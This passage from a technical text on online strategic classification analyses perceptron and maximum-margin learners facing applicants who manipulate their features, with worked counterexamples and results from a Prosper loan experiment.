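The zero-offset perceptron can make mistakes forever under any norm that is not a multiple of ℓ2. For example, with ℓ∞ distance and τ = 2, Shen and colleagues' construction has a +1 agent at (2, 1) and −1 agents at (−2, −1) and (2, 2). The benchmark weights are proportional to (3, −4), with γ* = 2/7.

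If the agent at (−2, −1) arrives first, the perceptron wrongly approves it and sets w = (2, 1). The published rule then requires 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6. The −1 agent at (2, 2) scores exactly 6 and gets approval without moving. The learner assumes that this agent has moved by the full budget and moves it back by 2 in each feature, to (0, 0). Adding or subtracting this proxy does not change w, so the perceptron repeats the mistake whenever the agent returns. These are the weights that failed the separability condition earlier. (A weighted Euclidean norm also counts as different from ℓ2 here, but rescaling the features turns it into ℓ2 and avoids the problem.)

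Even when γ* > τ, the perceptron can stop updating at a classifier that still makes some agents move. In the earlier example with six agents, if the −1 agent at (1, −1) arrives first and the +1 agent at (2, 1) second, the perceptron makes two mistakes and reaches w = (1, 2) and b = 0. As before, the published rule classifies every agent correctly but makes the agent at (−1, 1) move. The perceptron therefore never updates again, and that agent moves every time it applies. If the weights must be non-negative, the perceptron reaches w = (0, 1) and b = −1 after the first mistake alone. This w has the same direction as the benchmark's, but the published threshold is x₂ ≥ 1.5, so all four +1 agents must move.

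The strategic maximum-margin algorithm can get stuck when γ* < τ. In the earlier example with +1 agents at (0, 1) and (−2, 1) and a −1 agent at (−2, −1), γ* is 1 and τ is √2. If each arrival is equally likely to be any of the three, the agent at (−2, 1) is the last of them to appear with probability 1/3. In that case, the learner has already separated the other two with w proportional to (1, 1) and a margin of √2. The agent at (−2, 1) is on the unshifted hyperplane, so it moves √2 to (−1, 2) and gets approval. Its label is +1, so the learner keeps the report as the proxy. This proxy lies at the current margin, so it leaves the solution unchanged. The learner makes no further mistakes, but the agent moves every time and the learner never sees its true features.

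One inconsistent record can also make the strategic perceptron keep making mistakes indefinitely. In an example by Ahmadi and colleagues, τ is 5 and a −1 agent at (4, 3) arrives first, which sets w = (−4, −3). Four more agents then arrive in a repeating cycle: (−1, −7) with label −1, (3, 2) with +1, (−1, 7) with −1 and (3, −2) with +1. The sign of the first feature separates these four, but the perceptron misclassifies all of them in every cycle. The first record turned w more than 90 degrees away from (1, 0), and updates using the proxies no longer turn it back. The ordinary perceptron has a mistake bound that degrades gradually with such errors. Ahmadi and colleagues left open whether a strategic learner can have a similar bound in terms of the true features.

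### Unknown and unequal budgets

A learner that does not know τ can guess it and use the agents' reports to detect a bad guess. If the guess is too high, agents may report points inside the band that should be empty. If it is too low by more than γ*/2, the perceptron may exceed the mistake bound that would hold for a good guess. Ahmadi and colleagues use these two signals in a binary search. For Euclidean distance and a zero offset, the total number of mistakes is of order (D²/γ*²) ln(D/γ*), so not knowing the budget adds only a logarithmic factor. For weighted ℓ1 distance, the method works only if agents can change a single known feature. If they can change several, a learner that does not know the manipulation costs cannot tell which feature an agent changed.

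The strategic perceptron also makes finitely many mistakes when budgets differ by at most γ*/2, provided the learner uses the smallest budget. A suitable linear rule can tolerate a difference of 2γ*, four times as large.

These algorithms let agents move in any direction. Another model uses a manipulation graph, which lists the feature vectors that each agent can switch to. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives a mistake bound for this model that grows with the largest number of alternatives any agent has. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) refines this bound.

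### The loan experiment

Shen and colleagues tested the algorithms on 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, with six features each. To make the data separable, they fitted a support vector machine and removed every record that it misclassified or that lay within ρ of its boundary. With ρ = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, this left 16,580, 16,271 and 15,560 records. They simulated the applicants' responses with Euclidean costs and budgets of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times ρ. The perceptron used a free offset.

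The table gives the totals after 15,000 rounds. Each cell lists the strategic maximum-margin algorithm, then the gradient version, then the perceptron.

| ρ | τ | Mistakes | Manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 9 / 308 / 985 | 2 / 70 / 83 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 9 / 309 / 954 | 9 / 96 / 102 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 9 / 310 / 1,017 | 45 / 121 / 131 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 9 / 130 / 861 | 4 / 63 / 155 |
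| 0.02 | 0.020 | 9 / 130 / 799 | 13 / 81 / 184 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 9 / 128 / 823 | 97 / 94 / 209 |
| 0.04 | 0.032 | 9 / 319 / 631 | 4 / 175 / 241 |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 9 / 311 / 630 | 15 / 243 / 312 |
| 0.04 | 0.048 | 9 / 311 / 625 | 197 / 304 / 355 |

The strategic maximum-margin algorithm made all nine of its mistakes in the first 250 rounds. The other two algorithms were still making mistakes at the end, and the perceptron misclassified up to 6.8% of all applicants.

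The results for manipulation are less one-sided. Shen and colleagues write that the strategic maximum-margin algorithm caused the fewest manipulations in every case, but in their table it caused 97 with ρ = 0.02 and τ = 0.024, while the gradient version caused 94. The exceptions are larger on simulated data. With ρ = 0.04 and τ = 0.048, the strategic maximum-margin algorithm caused 547 manipulations, the gradient version 425 and the perceptron 534.

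The full threshold shift probably explains this. When τ exceeds γ*, the shift makes some +1 agents move even at the benchmark, so a learner that gets closer to the benchmark won't necessarily cause fewer manipulations. Halving the shift would leave everyone truthful at the benchmark in all these settings, because τ is at most 1.2ρ and 2γ* is at least 2ρ. Shen and colleagues did not test a smaller shift.

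The strategic maximum-margin algorithm also came closest to the benchmark, but for ρ = 0.01 and 0.04 its distance from the benchmark levelled off at about 0.001. This happened because early on, while the classifier was still poor, an applicant misreported a record that helps determine the benchmark. Each record appeared only once, so the learner never saw the true version. When Shen and colleagues ran through the data a second time for ρ = 0.01 and τ = 0.008, the algorithm converged to high accuracy.

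This accuracy takes more computation. Running 15,000 rounds took about 25 seconds for the strategic maximum-margin algorithm, under 6 seconds for the gradient version and half a second for the perceptron. The maximum-margin algorithm re-solves its optimization problem only when a new proxy reduces the margin. Without this shortcut, a run could take up to 2,000 seconds.

### Noisy reports and missing labels

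Shen and colleagues then added random noise to every reported feature, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01. With the larger noise and ρ = 0.01, the strategic maximum-margin algorithm made more than 7,200 mistakes, against about 470 for the gradient version and 1,000 for the perceptron. The noise made the proxies inseparable, so the solution to the maximum-margin problem became w = 0 and b = 0, which approves everyone. About 61% of these applicants have label −1, so judging by the number of mistakes, the collapse probably came after roughly 3,000 rounds. The algorithm never recovers, because adding more proxies cannot make the data separable again.

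In the other noisy settings, the full algorithm made the fewest mistakes, between 11 and 206. Noise barely changed the perceptron's results, and the gradient version made fewer mistakes than the perceptron in every setting. The gradient version is the safest of the three when reports may be noisy, although its guarantees do not cover noise. A soft margin would be a natural fix for the full algorithm, but the proofs above assume that the proxies are separable.

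In the experiment, the learner also sees the label of every applicant it refuses, whereas a real bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) studies a learner that sees labels only for the agents it approves. Those labels are noisy, at a rate that can vary with the features. Shen and colleagues' algorithms would need changes to work in this setting. For example, if the first applicant defaulted, the learner would refuse everyone in the start-up phase while waiting for a +1 label, and so would never see one.
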